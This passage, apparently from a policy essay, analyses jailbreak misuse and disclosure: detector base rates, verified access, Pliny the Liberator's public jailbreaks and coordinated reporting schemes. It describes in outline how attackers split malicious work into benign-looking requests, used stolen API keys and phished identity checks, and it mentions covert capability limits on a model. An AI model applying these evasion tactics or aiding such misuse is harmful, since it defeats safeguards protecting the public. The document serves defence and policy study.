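Neither the developers nor the researchers who have studied jailbreakers report what share of jailbreak attempts are malicious. Anthropic's analysis of 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026 is the nearest thing to a count. Calculating a share would also require the number of accounts that tried to jailbreak Claude that year without meaning harm. Some of the 832 may never have used a jailbreak. The number of accounts doesn't show how many people were involved, since one Iranian operation spread its work over 16 organisations it had registered with Anthropic. The analysis leaves out everyone Anthropic failed to catch.

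Anthropic says it chose the cases in its 2026 report because they were notable and new, and that they aren't typical misuse. Together with the studies of hobbyists, these cases establish that both harmless and malicious jailbreakers exist, but not what proportion mean harm. It could be one in ten or one in 100,000.

### Why one request seldom reveals intent

When the Nigerian army dug trenches around its bases, Boko Haram fighters asked an AI model how to make a motorcycle jump a gap. Aleke reports that one former commander told Juelich they gave it the type of motorcycle and the distance. A stunt rider would ask the same question with the same details, and the fighters had no need to mention the harm they planned to do after the jump.

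People who expect a refusal can also hide their purpose. The Yemeni cell concealed which products its software was for. Another user posed as a manufacturer in the US defence sector when he sought help with a weapon for destroying torpedoes, although Anthropic believes he was connected to a Chinese manufacturer. The Iranian operation divided malware and fake login pages into requests that each looked like ordinary web development. Claude refused nine times out of ten when the operator asked for something openly malicious, but its guardrails were less reliable when he spread the pieces over several smaller sessions.

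Asking users about their purpose isn't enough for a developer to tell who intends harm. A security tester working for a client will say that the client gave permission, and so will a spy. A model that sees only the conversation can't check with the client, so accepting the claim means helping the spy and rejecting it means turning away the tester.

Some people do state their intentions. The fraudster with the Telegram channel asked Gemini how much he could earn from one round of pump-and-dump, in which a seller talks up the price of an asset and then sells it to the people he has persuaded. According to Trend Micro, the jailbroken model didn't react. Better inference would hardly have helped, because he had already stated his intention. But an alarming request is in general poor evidence of intent to do harm, since many of the hobbyists in the earlier interviews asked for terrible things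 as a game.

### Judging the request instead of the person

A developer can avoid guessing at motives by deciding which kinds of help are too dangerous to give to anyone. Anthropic does this with its four categories of cyber request and has published detailed examples of them.

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, spyware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
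| High-risk dual use | Testing a client's defences by attacking them, writing working attack code, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block until Anthropic can limit access to people it knows to be trustworthy |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that existing tools can find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
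| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches, taking malware apart to see how it works | Allow, though some mistaken blocks will occur |

The prohibited requests all help attackers much more than defenders, though defenders do need some of them. For instance, a company may want to know whether an intruder could evade its antivirus software, and the only sure way to find out is to try. Anthropic blocks help with this anyway, because real attackers do it so often and the possible harm is so great. A refusal is therefore not evidence of what the person who asked intended.

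Anthropic concedes that high-risk dual use can't really be judged from the request. It writes that a legitimate penetration test differs from a burglary in its context: "who is doing the work, and under what authorization?" A classifier that reads only the conversation can't establish either, so for now Fable 5 is supposed to refuse both professionals and criminals.

Where a request falls in this scheme also depends on what other companies' models can do. Finding a flaw that no other widely available model can find is high-risk, but once several models can find it, Anthropic would rather let Fable 5 find it too, so that somebody fixes it. The same request could therefore get a different answer a few months later.

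Judging requests in this way means the developer doesn't have to judge the people making them, which it can't do reliably. It also treats a curious teenager and a spy the same if both ask for ransomware. It works less well against people who split their work across several requests. Each of the Iranian operator's small web-development jobs could pass as benign, and the motorcycle question wouldn't fall into any of the four categories. To catch such people, a developer has to look beyond the single request, which again requires judging the person.

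### Why a good detector flags mostly harmless accounts

As an invented example, suppose 1,000,000 accounts probe a model's guardrails, and 100 of them belong to people who mean harm. The developer's detector catches 99% of the harmful accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, which is probably more accurate than a developer could realistically expect.

The detector catches 99 of the 100 harmful accounts. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless ones, or 9,999. The developer has a list of 10,098 accounts, of which 99, or about 1%, are harmful.

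Most flagged accounts are harmless because harmless accounts are so numerous that even a small error rate results in many of them being flagged. Many people find this surprising, because they expect a detector that is right 99% of the time to be right about 99% of the accounts it flags. An account picked at random has odds of 1 to 9,999 of being harmful. A harmful account is 99 times as likely to be flagged as a harmless one (99% divided by 1%), so a flag multiplies those odds by 99, raising them to 1 to 101.

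A flag still justifies a closer look, because a flagged account is about a hundred times more likely to be harmful than an account picked at random. If an employee spends ten minutes on each flagged account, the whole list takes about 1,680 hours, or 42 working weeks for one person, which is manageable for a large company. Banning everyone on the list would be much faster, but it would ban about 101 harmless people for every harmful one.

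The result depends heavily on the share of malicious accounts, which nobody knows. If 10,000 of the million meant harm, the same detector would catch 9,900 of them and wrongly flag 9,900 others, so half of the flagged accounts would be harmful. The result also depends on the false-alarm rate. If only 100 accounts were harmful but the false-alarm rate were 0.01%, about half of the flagged accounts would again be harmful. Catching the one harmful account that the detector missed would barely change these proportions.

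Adding a second test can help as much as improving the first. Suppose the developer runs the 10,098 flagged accounts through another detector with the same error rates. If the two detectors' mistakes are independent, about 98 harmful accounts and 100 harmless ones will remain flagged. But two detectors that read the same conversation will often make the same mistakes. For example, a novelist plotting a fictional poisoning may set off both. The developer gains more from a second test that uses a different kind of evidence, though each kind has drawbacks.

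### Reading across conversations

A developer can look at the rest of the account's activity. Anthropic concluded from the 832 accounts it banned that high-risk users now differ from low-risk ones in orchestration, roughly how well they organise AI systems to do the work, rather than in technical skill. The Yemeni cell, for example, ran several copies of Claude at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third checking the code. A developer might not recognise the project from any one of these sessions. Similarly, a user in China spent much of a project on software for analysing radars and air defences, and partway through changed the software's default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan.

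Running several AI agents at once isn't enough reason to suspect someone, since plenty of honest programmers do it too. The developer also has to know what the agents are working on, which requires a person or software to read the conversations.

Everyone loses some privacy this way. The developer must store conversations before it knows which ones matter, as Anthropic now does for 30 days with Fable 5. In the invented example, 999,900 people with no harmful plans would have their chats kept and searched to find 100 people. Some of those chats will contain medical worries, unpublished work or a client's secrets, and a thief might want the stored copies.

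An account's history can also mislead. Anthropic linked nine accounts to the Russian drone team, but eight of them had done only ordinary freelance work, so someone who reviewed those eight separately would have had no reason to worry. For a month, one French-speaking hacktivist ran his campaign entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that identify a customer's software to the model, and mixed his requests in with those of the keys' owners. A developer that spotted the attack would at first have traced it to a key owner's account.

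Investigators can also look outside the service. OpenAI connected malware developers among its users to Russian-speaking criminal groups because it saw them post evidence of their activities in a Telegram channel for such groups. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists intelligence partners and open sources among the ways the company learns of misuse. A post boasting of a crime is much better evidence than a suspicious prompt. But searching for such posts takes investigators' time, so it suits a handful of serious cases, and matching customers to what they write elsewhere under another name is more intrusive than reading their chats. Many hobbyists who jailbreak models also use pseudonyms, and a developer that routinely looked them up would frighten off people who might have reported something useful.

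### Questions about carrying a plan out

Someone who jailbreaks a model for fun can stop once it answers, but someone with a plan is more likely to come back, because they can't get the materials or what they made doesn't work. The Yemeni cell, which returned after its rocket test failed, is an unusually clear example. Such follow-up questions suggest that the person is acting on the answers, which a developer can't tell from a single question.

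Practical follow-up questions don't show that the person is acting badly. An apprentice locksmith who can't open their first lock and a chemist whose experiment has failed will also come back with detailed questions. Such questions distinguish people who are doing something from people who are only asking, so a detector that relies on them will bother working professionals more than idle hobbyists. Some of those professionals will learn to ask vaguer questions and get worse help.

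If a developer waits for the follow-up, the model has already answered the first question. The follow-up may also go to another company's model. Boko Haram's units moved between models from different companies, so no single company would necessarily have seen both the question and the follow-up.

### Verified access

Developers can also let people prove that they can be trusted. In a verified-access programme, a security professional might show the developer who they are, whom they work for and what they have permission to test. The developer then relaxes the classifiers for that person's account. This avoids the base-rate problem of picking 100 harmful people out of a million, because the developer starts by refusing everyone the riskiest help and then admits people one at a time. Anthropic has something similar in mind. It says it will block high-risk dual use only until it can limit access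 to "known good actors", and it already restricts Mythos 5 to a small number of partners.

Identity verification would reduce professionals' privacy. They would have to hand over identity documents and perhaps the names of clients who would rather not disclose that they are having their defences tested. Criminals could also steal such documents. One Russian-speaking group in Anthropic's 2026 report lured people to imitation websites that passed them through a genuine identity check and captured their documents and verified sessions.

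Vetting testers by their professional credentials would exclude people who can't easily prove what they do. An employee of a large security firm can, but it is harder for a student, a freelancer between clients, a self-taught tester or anyone in a country the developer doesn't serve. One of the jailbreakers Inie and colleagues interviewed did inventory at a weed farm. He might be good at finding weaknesses and still fail every test of professional standing. A programme could admit such people based on their past work, but checking that work takes longer than checking an identity document.

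Credentials are weak evidence of good intentions. One of the extortionists with suspected links to ShinyHunters claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that he had also broken into. Two members of a Chinese-speaking espionage group were undergraduates, and one of them had been an intern at a security company and was interviewing for a job at another. The extortionist and the former intern might both have looked like promising applicants.

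Verified accounts are also worth stealing. The Russian-speaking group that captured identity checks later attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, saying it wanted to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. The group failed, according to Anthropic, but stole several customers' keys. A developer that grants special access therefore still has to monitor how people use it, including by reading the conversations of professionals who have submitted their documents.

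## The case for publishing jailbreaks at once

Verified access and private bounties both let the developer choose who tests its models and what the public hears about the results. Jailbreakers who publish at once reject that arrangement. They argue that outsiders must be able to check a developer's safety claims, that others will find the same jailbreak anyway, and that public embarrassment gets companies to fix problems. They also think that a company should not decide what adults may read, and that private channels for reporting jailbreaks either don't exist or are used to keep people quiet.

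### Pliny the Liberator

The best-known of these jailbreakers goes by Pliny the Liberator. OpenAI launched GPT-4o at about 10:30 a.m. Pacific time on 13 May 2024. He posted a jailbreak for it on X at 2:29 p.m., according to VentureBeat (2024), which then interviewed him by direct message.

He said he did it partly because he hated being told he couldn't do something, and each new jailbreak felt like a personal victory over a company's researchers. He also wanted people to see what AI could really do and to realise that guardrails were "relatively fruitless endeavors". Jailbreaks also gave people harmless things that models refused, such as jokes, songs and medical analysis. He thought removing the restrictions would serve freedom of information and make a future conflict between humans and sentient AI less likely. When asked about people who consider jailbreaking dangerous or unethical, he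 said it was the opposite, because "offense is the best defense". The companies had sent him warnings but never banned him, and he thought most of them realised that public red teaming was a public service that helped them do their job.

He was doing some paid red teaming at the time, so the attention may have helped him find work. But he has also turned work down. The December 2025 podcast episode *Jailbreaking AGI*, from Latent Space, presents him as a leader of BT6, a group of 28 hackers who refuse projects whose data they can't publish. By then he was calling guardrails "security theater", arguing that freely downloadable models were close behind the restricted ones.

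### OpenAI's open-weight models, August 2025

In early August 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight models, its first since 2019. Anyone can download and run such models. OpenAI said they resisted jailbreaks about as well as its earlier model o4-mini on standard benchmarks. On 6 August, Pliny announced on X that he had broken them. His screenshots appeared to show instructions for making methamphetamine, Molotov cocktails, the nerve agent VX and malware. Gülen (2025), in *New OpenAI models are jailbreaked on day 1*, treats the bypass as fact but cites only Pliny's post, and a screenshot can't show that a recipe works.

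At the time, OpenAI was running a $500,000 challenge for outsiders to report new risks in the models. Gülen supposes that posting publicly probably hurt Pliny's eligibility, but he cites no rule to support this. The jailbreak might not have counted as new anyway, because it closely resembled ones Pliny had used on earlier OpenAI models.

Immediate publication is easier to defend for these models than for most. People who download a model can retrain it to stop refusing, so they don't need a jailbreak prompt. OpenAI had allowed for this by testing versions it had deliberately trained for dangerous work in biology and hacking, and its safety advisers concluded that even these stayed below its high-risk thresholds. If the advisers were right, a jailbreak could do only limited harm, and even if they were wrong, refusals would not have stopped a determined attacker for long. An embargo would also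 have achieved little, because OpenAI couldn't fix the copies people already had.

### The dispute over Fable 5, June 2026

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and Pliny soon claimed to have "liberated" it. He said he had obtained useful information on hacking, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. He posted screenshots and what he said was the model's system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* points out that Anthropic has not confirmed that the prompt is genuine.

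Anthropic told SecurityWeek that Pliny had only got the model to continue after it refused, which is possible with nearly all language models. It said he had not got past the separate classifiers that protect against the most dangerous uses. According to the company, some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5, and the rest contained general information that was already public. The company also reviewed recent use of the model and found no sign that anyone had obtained dangerous help.

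Pliny may have made an honest mistake about which model he was talking to. On sensitive subjects, Fable 5 automatically hands the conversation to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, and a user could mistake that model's answer for Fable 5's. If that happened, the safeguard worked as designed. This is a guess, because Anthropic didn't say which model produced the outputs.

Nobody independent seems to have settled the dispute, but Schneier (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* that the restriction on cyberattacks "was bypassed within days", without describing any test of his own. That same week, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to the model. The order seems to have followed a different bypass, found by Amazon, which Anthropic called "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" (quoted by Willison), though 0DIN's *One jailbreak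 made headlines. We already had 11* attributed the order to Pliny's post.

### The fact, the method and the output

A screenshot of a jailbreak may reveal that a bypass exists, the method that produced it and the model's harmful answer. A jailbreaker can publish the first without the other two, for example by announcing that a named model gave detailed help with a nerve agent but withholding the prompt and the model's answer.

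Anthropic did something similar in February 2025, when it challenged the public to get past new classifiers guarding against chemical weapons. Jan Leike of Anthropic announced that somebody had passed all eight levels of the test, after participants had sent about 300,000 messages and spent an estimated 3,700 hours in total (The Decoder, 2025). He added that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak. The public learned that people could beat the classifiers and roughly how much work it took, and the announcement gave attackers no prompt to copy.

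Publishing only the fact that a jailbreak exists still carries some risk. In October 2026, a security firm mistakenly released a video of an attack on newly found flaws in PHP, a programming language used by many websites. The video gave away few details, but according to an account quoted by Willison, it helped other people build working attacks sooner. An announcement that a chatbot can be jailbroken probably helps attackers less, because most of them already assume it can be. But a jailbreaker who shows more evidence also gives more clues about the method.

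### Checking what developers claim

The most persuasive argument is that publication lets the public check a developer's safety claims. A developer benefits when people believe its model is safe, and outsiders can't see most of the developer's evidence. If Pliny's screenshots were genuine, they showed that a model with a respectable benchmark score could still fail within hours against a skilled attacker. They didn't refute OpenAI's claim, which was only that the models did about as well as o4-mini.

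Announcing a jailbreak without the prompt is a poor check, though, because readers have to take somebody's word for it. In the Fable 5 dispute, they had to choose between Pliny's word and Anthropic's, and only Anthropic could see the logs. A prompt that outsiders could run would have helped show whether the classifiers had failed, but it would still have taken a chemist or a security expert to judge whether the answers were dangerous.

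During Anthropic's test in February 2025, a fault in the interface let Pliny and others move up through the levels without jailbreaking the model, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic claims new AI security method blocks 95% of jailbreaks*. A screenshot of the level they had reached would have looked like evidence of a successful jailbreak.

An independent tester can check a jailbreak method without making it public. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in July 2026, it disclosed in its safety documentation that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that OpenAI had given pre-launch access, had found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks, often within hours. The disclosure was at least as damaging as anything Pliny has posted, and more credible. Public checking therefore requires publishing the fact that a jailbreak exists and letting someone other than the developer see the method.

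Jailbreakers can reply that invited testers need the developer's permission and see only what the developer lets them see, which is a good reason to want uninvited testing as well. But an uninvited tester could show the prompt to a few independent experts and publish their verdict instead of the prompt itself.

### Whether others will find it anyway

0DIN, which makes a tool for scanning models for jailbreaks, says it already had 11 working jailbreaks for Fable 5 when Pliny's made the news. It considers 11 a minimum because the government's order cut its testing short. The company has an interest in making such scanning look necessary, but its claim fits Barton-Cooper and Gleave's report of many universal jailbreaks in some leading models.

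This shows that other people find jailbreaks, but not that they find the same one. 0DIN doesn't say that any of its 11 matched Pliny's. It also tests models against catalogues of known attacks, so it relies partly on what others have published. If people find a jailbreak by working from earlier posts, that is weak evidence that they would have found it without them.

The argument is also getting weaker as models improve. 0DIN counted 130 working jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.7, 91 for Opus 4.8 and 11 for Fable 5. An attacker who can choose among 130 jailbreaks gains little from one more, and the developer gains little by blocking one. When only a few work, a new one helps the attacker more, and blocking it helps the developer more. The counts don't show how serious each jailbreak was, but the trend suggests that publication did less harm in 2024 than it would now.

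Whether others would find a jailbreak by themselves depends largely on who they are. A state's hackers may well do so. But Boko Haram's units relied on trainers, and many of the jailbreak messages in the 2023 chat logs were copies. People who rely on trainers or copy messages may never have a jailbreak unless somebody gives them one.

If others are certain to find a jailbreak, publishing the method does less harm, but that isn't a reason to publish it. The developer would have reason to want to know about the jailbreak quickly, and a private message would be enough for that.

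### Whether publicity gets jailbreaks fixed

Publicity can change what an AI developer does. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic launched Fable 5 with covert limits on some of its capabilities and withdrew them within days, after AI researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage". But those limits were a policy, and a company can reverse a policy much more easily than it can make a model resist jailbreaks.

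Pliny's own record is less encouraging. He told VentureBeat that, as far as he knew, no company had ever fully patched any of his jailbreaks. When someone told him that one had stopped working, he could revive it with a few retries or small changes of wording. VentureBeat writes that OpenAI did patch the GPT-4o prompt. Both may be true, since a company can block one wording without fixing the underlying weakness. Fifteen months later he used a similar jailbreak on the open-weight models, which suggests that OpenAI had blocked only the wording.

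He can't easily argue both that guardrails are futile and that publishing jailbreaks gets them fixed. In the same interview, he called red teaming the best chance of finding harmful flaws and patching them in time. His later view is more consistent. On the podcast, he argued that real safety work happens in the physical world and that developers are wasting effort restricting models. Someone who believes this publishes jailbreaks to persuade companies to give up on guardrails, so he needn't mind if the flaws are never fixed.

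People who want a jailbreak fixed need to send the method to the developer. Whether the public needs it too depends on how the developer responds. A company that hears only that a jailbreak exists can dismiss it, as software vendors once dismissed flaws as "theoretical". But if the company has received a working prompt and done nothing, saying so publicly already puts pressure on it. Publishing the prompt as well would add pressure, but it would also give everyone the prompt before the fix.

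### What adults may read

The freedom-of-information argument is the only one of the five that clearly requires publishing the method immediately. Someone who wants an answer that a model refuses to give needs the method, because knowing that a jailbreak exists doesn't help them get the answer.

Some of what jailbreaks unlock is defensible. Pliny's prompt for GPT-4o made it write explicit lyrics and attempt to diagnose X-ray images, according to VentureBeat. An adult might reasonably want either. Voters didn't choose these rules, and Anthropic's safety margin blocks some harmless requests by design. A novelist who can't get help with a murder scene has a real complaint, even if the developer apologizes for over-blocking.

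But a universal jailbreak that lets the novelist write a murder scene also lets other people get instructions for making a nerve agent. Whoever publishes it can't limit it to adults either, since teenagers read the same posts. A narrow jailbreak that unlocks only explicit lyrics avoids the first problem and is much easier to defend on these grounds.

The argument also weakens when the information is easy to find elsewhere. If Anthropic was right that Pliny's Fable 5 outputs contained only public information, they posed little danger but also made little new information available. A model can still be more useful than a library because it explains things and answers follow-up questions, but that also helps someone planning a poisoning, not just a novelist writing about one.

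This argument also conflicts with the hope that publicity gets jailbreaks fixed. Readers who rely on a jailbreak want it to keep working, so a post can't both serve them and force a repair.

### Missing channels and closed ones

Jailbreakers have good evidence that private channels are often missing, since few of the companies that Piao and colleagues studied say they accept reports of jailbreaks. Where channels exist, the developer controls them. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) explains that the program was invitation-only so that the company could answer submissions promptly. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* takes applications, and the company sets rewards at its own discretion, using an internal scoring guide. The NDAs that come with such bounties add to the suspicion that a company is paying for silence.

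Pliny refused to take part in a $30,000 bounty connected with Anthropic's classifier challenge. According to Latent Space, he complained of interface bugs, faulty judging and shifting goals, and demanded that the data be open. Open data would help other developers and academics, who could test their own models against the successful attacks. This requires publishing the methods, but not at once, since a collection of jailbreaks released a few months later would still be useful for research.

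The complaint that jailbreakers have nowhere to report is also becoming less true. Resilient Cyber notes that a new programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks opened after the Fable 5 affair on HackerOne, a platform companies use to receive reports of flaws. The programme covers only one area of harm. A jailbreaker who still has nowhere to report a bypass has a strong case for saying publicly that it exists and that the company won't take a report of it. Publishing the prompt itself is harder to justify this way, because the lack of a reporting channel doesn't make the prompt any safer to publish.

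### The jailbreak he kept back, July 2026

On 24 July 2026, Pliny announced that he had a universal jailbreak and would withhold it for a disclosure period, partly because he feared that publishing it would lead to more bans on models.

His reason for waiting is consistent with his earlier views. He wants everyone to have unrestricted access to AI, and a government would set back that aim if it responded to his post by taking a model away from everyone. He accepted that publishing at once can do more harm than good, at least to his own cause, without having to accept that guardrails work or that attackers learn much from his prompts.

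He had announced the jailbreak but withheld the method, so nobody who read the announcement could test it. People who want developers' safety claims checked in public should want this claim checked in public too. No independent tester seems to have publicly confirmed that the jailbreak worked, and there seems to be no public account of how the disclosure period ended. If Pliny is right that others will find the same flaws, somebody else may have been using the jailbreak while he waited.

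## The case for reporting privately and publishing later

Pliny did part of what advocates of coordinated disclosure ask for when he withheld his universal jailbreak. But he set his own timetable, and no independent tester was responsible for checking his claim. Most of the advocates' proposals are about who should set the timetable and who should check the claims.

### Three proposals from March 2025

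In March 2025, 34 people from universities, security firms and AI companies published *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. Two of them, Longpre and Appel (2025), summarise the paper in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. They argue that a flaw in one company's model often exists in another's too, but that researchers who find one tend to stay silent or tell only one company.

The paper's first proposal is to protect researchers. Many companies' terms of service forbid "reverse engineering" or automatic data collection, and a company could read such terms as a ban on testing. The group drafted safe-harbor wording that companies can copy into their policies.

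The second is to build better ways to report. Researchers would fill in a standard form that covers the system, the time, what went wrong, how to reproduce it and which policy it violates. If the flaw is in the model's answers, they would also state how often the bad answer appears, so a screenshot of one bad answer picked from many tries would no longer be enough. Companies would accept anonymous reports through a proper interface instead of an email address, and their bounties would cover safety as well as security.

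The third is a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would pass each report to everyone who needs it. Besides the developers, that might include companies that host the model or build products on it, government agencies and, after a delay, the public. For sensitive flaws, the Center would set the length of the delay and handle requests to extend it.

One of the 34 called the Center "a brilliant idea" in a post for Bugcrowd, which runs bug bounties for other companies and would probably gain business from such a system. But people from Google and Microsoft also worked on the paper, and their employers would be among those receiving the reports.

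### Better NDAs now, a clearinghouse later

Barton-Cooper and Gleave apply similar ideas to jailbreaks in their August 2026 essay. They start with four changes a company could make by itself.

They would keep NDAs but narrow them. A tester would still have to keep full prompts and harmful answers secret, but could describe the work in general terms once the company had fixed the jailbreak or an agreed period had passed. The tester could also tell governments and any other company whose model has the same weakness. The NDAs for OpenAI's and Anthropic's CBRN bounties don't clearly allow that.

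They also want companies to publish their grading rules in enough detail for a biosecurity or cybersecurity expert to apply them. A tester who disagreed with a grade could appeal to an independent expert. The company's leaders could overrule the expert, but the company would have to count each override in its published statistics. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large AI developers, has drafted a shared rating scheme for cyber jailbreaks, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the scheme before then.

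Some bounties last only a month or two and cover one product or one kind of attack, so a tester who finds something after the bounty closes has nowhere to send it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want channels that stay open all year and cover many kinds of harm. They also want companies to exchange jailbreaks and defences routinely, much as makers of self-driving cars share crash data.

Eventually, they want an independent clearinghouse to take over most of this work. It would accept reports from anyone whose identity it had checked, grade them with help from outside specialists, and notify all affected companies and the relevant government agencies at the same time. After the embargo, it would help the finder publish, pay a bounty from a fund financed by the companies, and release statistics on how common and severe jailbreaks are and how long each company takes to fix them. This goes further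 than the 2025 plan, in which the Center mainly routes reports and sets deadlines. Grading reports and paying bounties would make the clearinghouse more useful to finders, but it would depend on money from the companies whose jailbreaks it grades.

### One jailbreak at three companies

No such clearinghouse exists, so this example is invented. Nadia, a chemist who tests models in her spare time, finds a jailbreak that gets dangerous answers to most questions about chemical weapons. It works on models from two companies, Alder and Birch.

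On day 1, Nadia reports the jailbreak on a single form. She names the exact version of each model and says whether she used the app or a programming interface, which the developers need to know to find the problem. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 reporting systems and found that most have a field for only the model's name or leave the rest to an open text box. Nadia asked each model ten questions, 20 times each, and got useful answers in 160 of 200 tries from Alder's model and 130 of 200 from Birch's. She includes the prompt but not the answers, since a tester can produce those again. She also says that she hasn't told anyone else. Companies and coordinators told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know whether a flaw is already public, but only CERT/CC and Google ask about this on their forms.

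**Check.** A tester at the clearinghouse runs the prompt, and a second chemist judges whether the answers are correct and go beyond a textbook. The grade would be lower if the model had confidently given a recipe that doesn't work. The tester also tries the prompt on other leading models and finds that it works in 30 of 200 tries on a third model, Cedar's, which Nadia had never used.

On day 5, the clearinghouse sends the method to Alder, Birch and Cedar at the same time. If Alder heard first, its staff would know how to get past its competitors' guardrails before the competitors did. An early announcement by Alder could also prompt attackers to try the method on Birch and Cedar.

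During the embargo, everyone agrees to keep the method secret for 45 days, the period CERT/CC used for software vulnerabilities in 2001. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask only for a "reasonable" time. Meanwhile, the companies search their stored conversations for the jailbreak. If they find that criminals are already using it, secrecy protects fewer people, and the clearinghouse may want to warn the public sooner.

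Alder switches on a new classifier on day 12 and Birch on day 30. Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't list retesting among the clearinghouse's tasks, but it can hardly publish how long a fix took unless someone checks that the fix works. The tester runs Nadia's prompt again, then new variations of it, and then harmless questions about chemistry, since a classifier that blocked all chemistry questions would pass the first two tests. Alder passes all three. Birch blocks the original prompt every time but fails on 70 of 200 variations, so the underlying weakness remains. Its second attempt passes on day 44.

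Even if a jailbreak fails 200 times in a row in testing, its true success rate could be as high as about 1.5%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, someone who tried it 100 times would have a 78% chance of getting through at least once, assuming the tries were independent and account monitoring didn't catch the person first. Unlike a software patch, which often either closes the hole or doesn't, a jailbreak fix is better described by how many tries an attacker now needs.

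**Public account.** The embargo ends on day 50. Cedar has fixed nothing and asks for another month.

### What the public account should contain

The account of Nadia's jailbreak should state which kind of harm it concerned, which versions of which models it affected, its severity grade and how often it worked. It should also give the dates when each company received notice and when its fix passed the retest, so readers can see that Alder took a week and Birch took more than five weeks. It should say whether the companies found signs of earlier misuse, and credit Nadia if she wants to be named.

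An early public account of a jailbreak should omit the prompt, its variations and the models' answers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let finders describe their work "at a high level", but they don't specify how much detail that allows. Naming the general technique does little harm if it is already well known, but may give readers a strong hint if it is new. To check whether a draft reveals too much, a tester could give it to a skilled colleague who hasn't seen the prompt and see how far they get towards reproducing the jailbreak in an afternoon.

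Leaving out the method harms the public less than it would in ordinary software. People need a software advisory to work out whether they are affected and what to install. Most chatbot users have nothing to install, so they need the published account mainly to judge whether the company is careful. Companies that run their own copies of a downloadable model do need the details, but the clearinghouse could send the details privately to those it knew about.

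Cedar is a harder case because naming it shows attackers which model is still vulnerable, while leaving it out rewards it for being slow. The account doesn't include the prompt, so attackers would still have to find the jailbreak themselves. One short extension followed by publication seems reasonable, because a company that can extend the embargo indefinitely has little reason to hurry.

### FLARE-AI and its link to CERT/CC

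A tool for the first of these steps already exists. FLARE-AI, which Longpre and several colleagues released on 1 July 2026, is a free online form that turns one description of a flaw into a standard report for many recipients.

FLARE-AI's designers wanted to spare people repeated paperwork. The existing forms that Longpre and colleagues compared have between 7 and 53 fields. A conscientious researcher might want to notify a dozen organisations about one flaw, which could take a day or more, according to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026). The team consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. People who file reports wanted a short form, while people who receive them wanted a thorough one, so FLARE-AI requires six answers and offers up to 30 fields, showing only those that fit the case.

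The form's first questions are whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, FLARE-AI does not accept the report and refers the person to the authorities, because possessing the evidence may itself be a crime. Otherwise, FLARE-AI suggests recipients, and the reporter either chooses among them or downloads the report to send themselves.

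People who find a jailbreak can report it privately to CERT/CC. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, CERT/CC staff will review these reports and, where warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. They can also check whether other products share the weakness. Lauren McIlvenny, who advised the project, says that people who report a problem in one system are "not looking across all the vendors".

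In April 2025, CERT/CC issued a public notice about two jailbreaks that affected several companies' chatbots. This was progress, because CERT/CC had once been unable to work out whom to notify about a weakness shared by many classifiers. It also shows that an established coordinator can issue a joint notice about jailbreaks, so this doesn't require a new institution.

There is little evidence yet that people use FLARE-AI. Zhu and colleagues launched it as a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations, and invited readers to submit a "first test report". Before that, security researchers had tested prototypes by reporting real flaws they had already discovered. They found ambiguous terms and missing "unknown" options, which the team corrected. Longpre and colleagues leave it to future research to find out whether the tool leads to more reports or faster fixes.

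### What the large developers share with one another

The Frontier Model Forum runs a more private system. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they signed a voluntary agreement to share information about attackers, jailbreaks and other flaws, and dangerous capabilities of their models. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* mentions an earlier trial in which the Forum alerted researchers at other member companies to several jailbreaks that Anthropic had published.

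Members may use the information they receive only for safety and security, such as improving their defences or testing their own models. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* explains that companies withhold information if they fear that sharing it will expose them to regulators, lawsuits or competitors. The limits on use should ease the fear of competitors, because they bar members from using another company's disclosed jailbreak in advertisements.

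Outsiders know little about how much the members share. The Future of Life Institute (2025), in *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications*, called the details of the agreement's use unclear. In February 2026, the Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks, among other things, and that this had helped them make their models safer. In May the Forum reported "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies. Neither document gives the number of jailbreaks shared or an example of a company fixing one because another had warned it. It is reasonable to believe that members do share, since six companies could contradict the Forum if they didn't. How much this helps is unknown, so Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish figures.

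A test by FAR.AI, Gleave's organisation, gives some reason to doubt that sharing is enough. Its press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), describes how staff combined more than 60 publicly documented jailbreak techniques into 1,500 attacks on each of four models. They counted an attack as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area.

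| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Approximate cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
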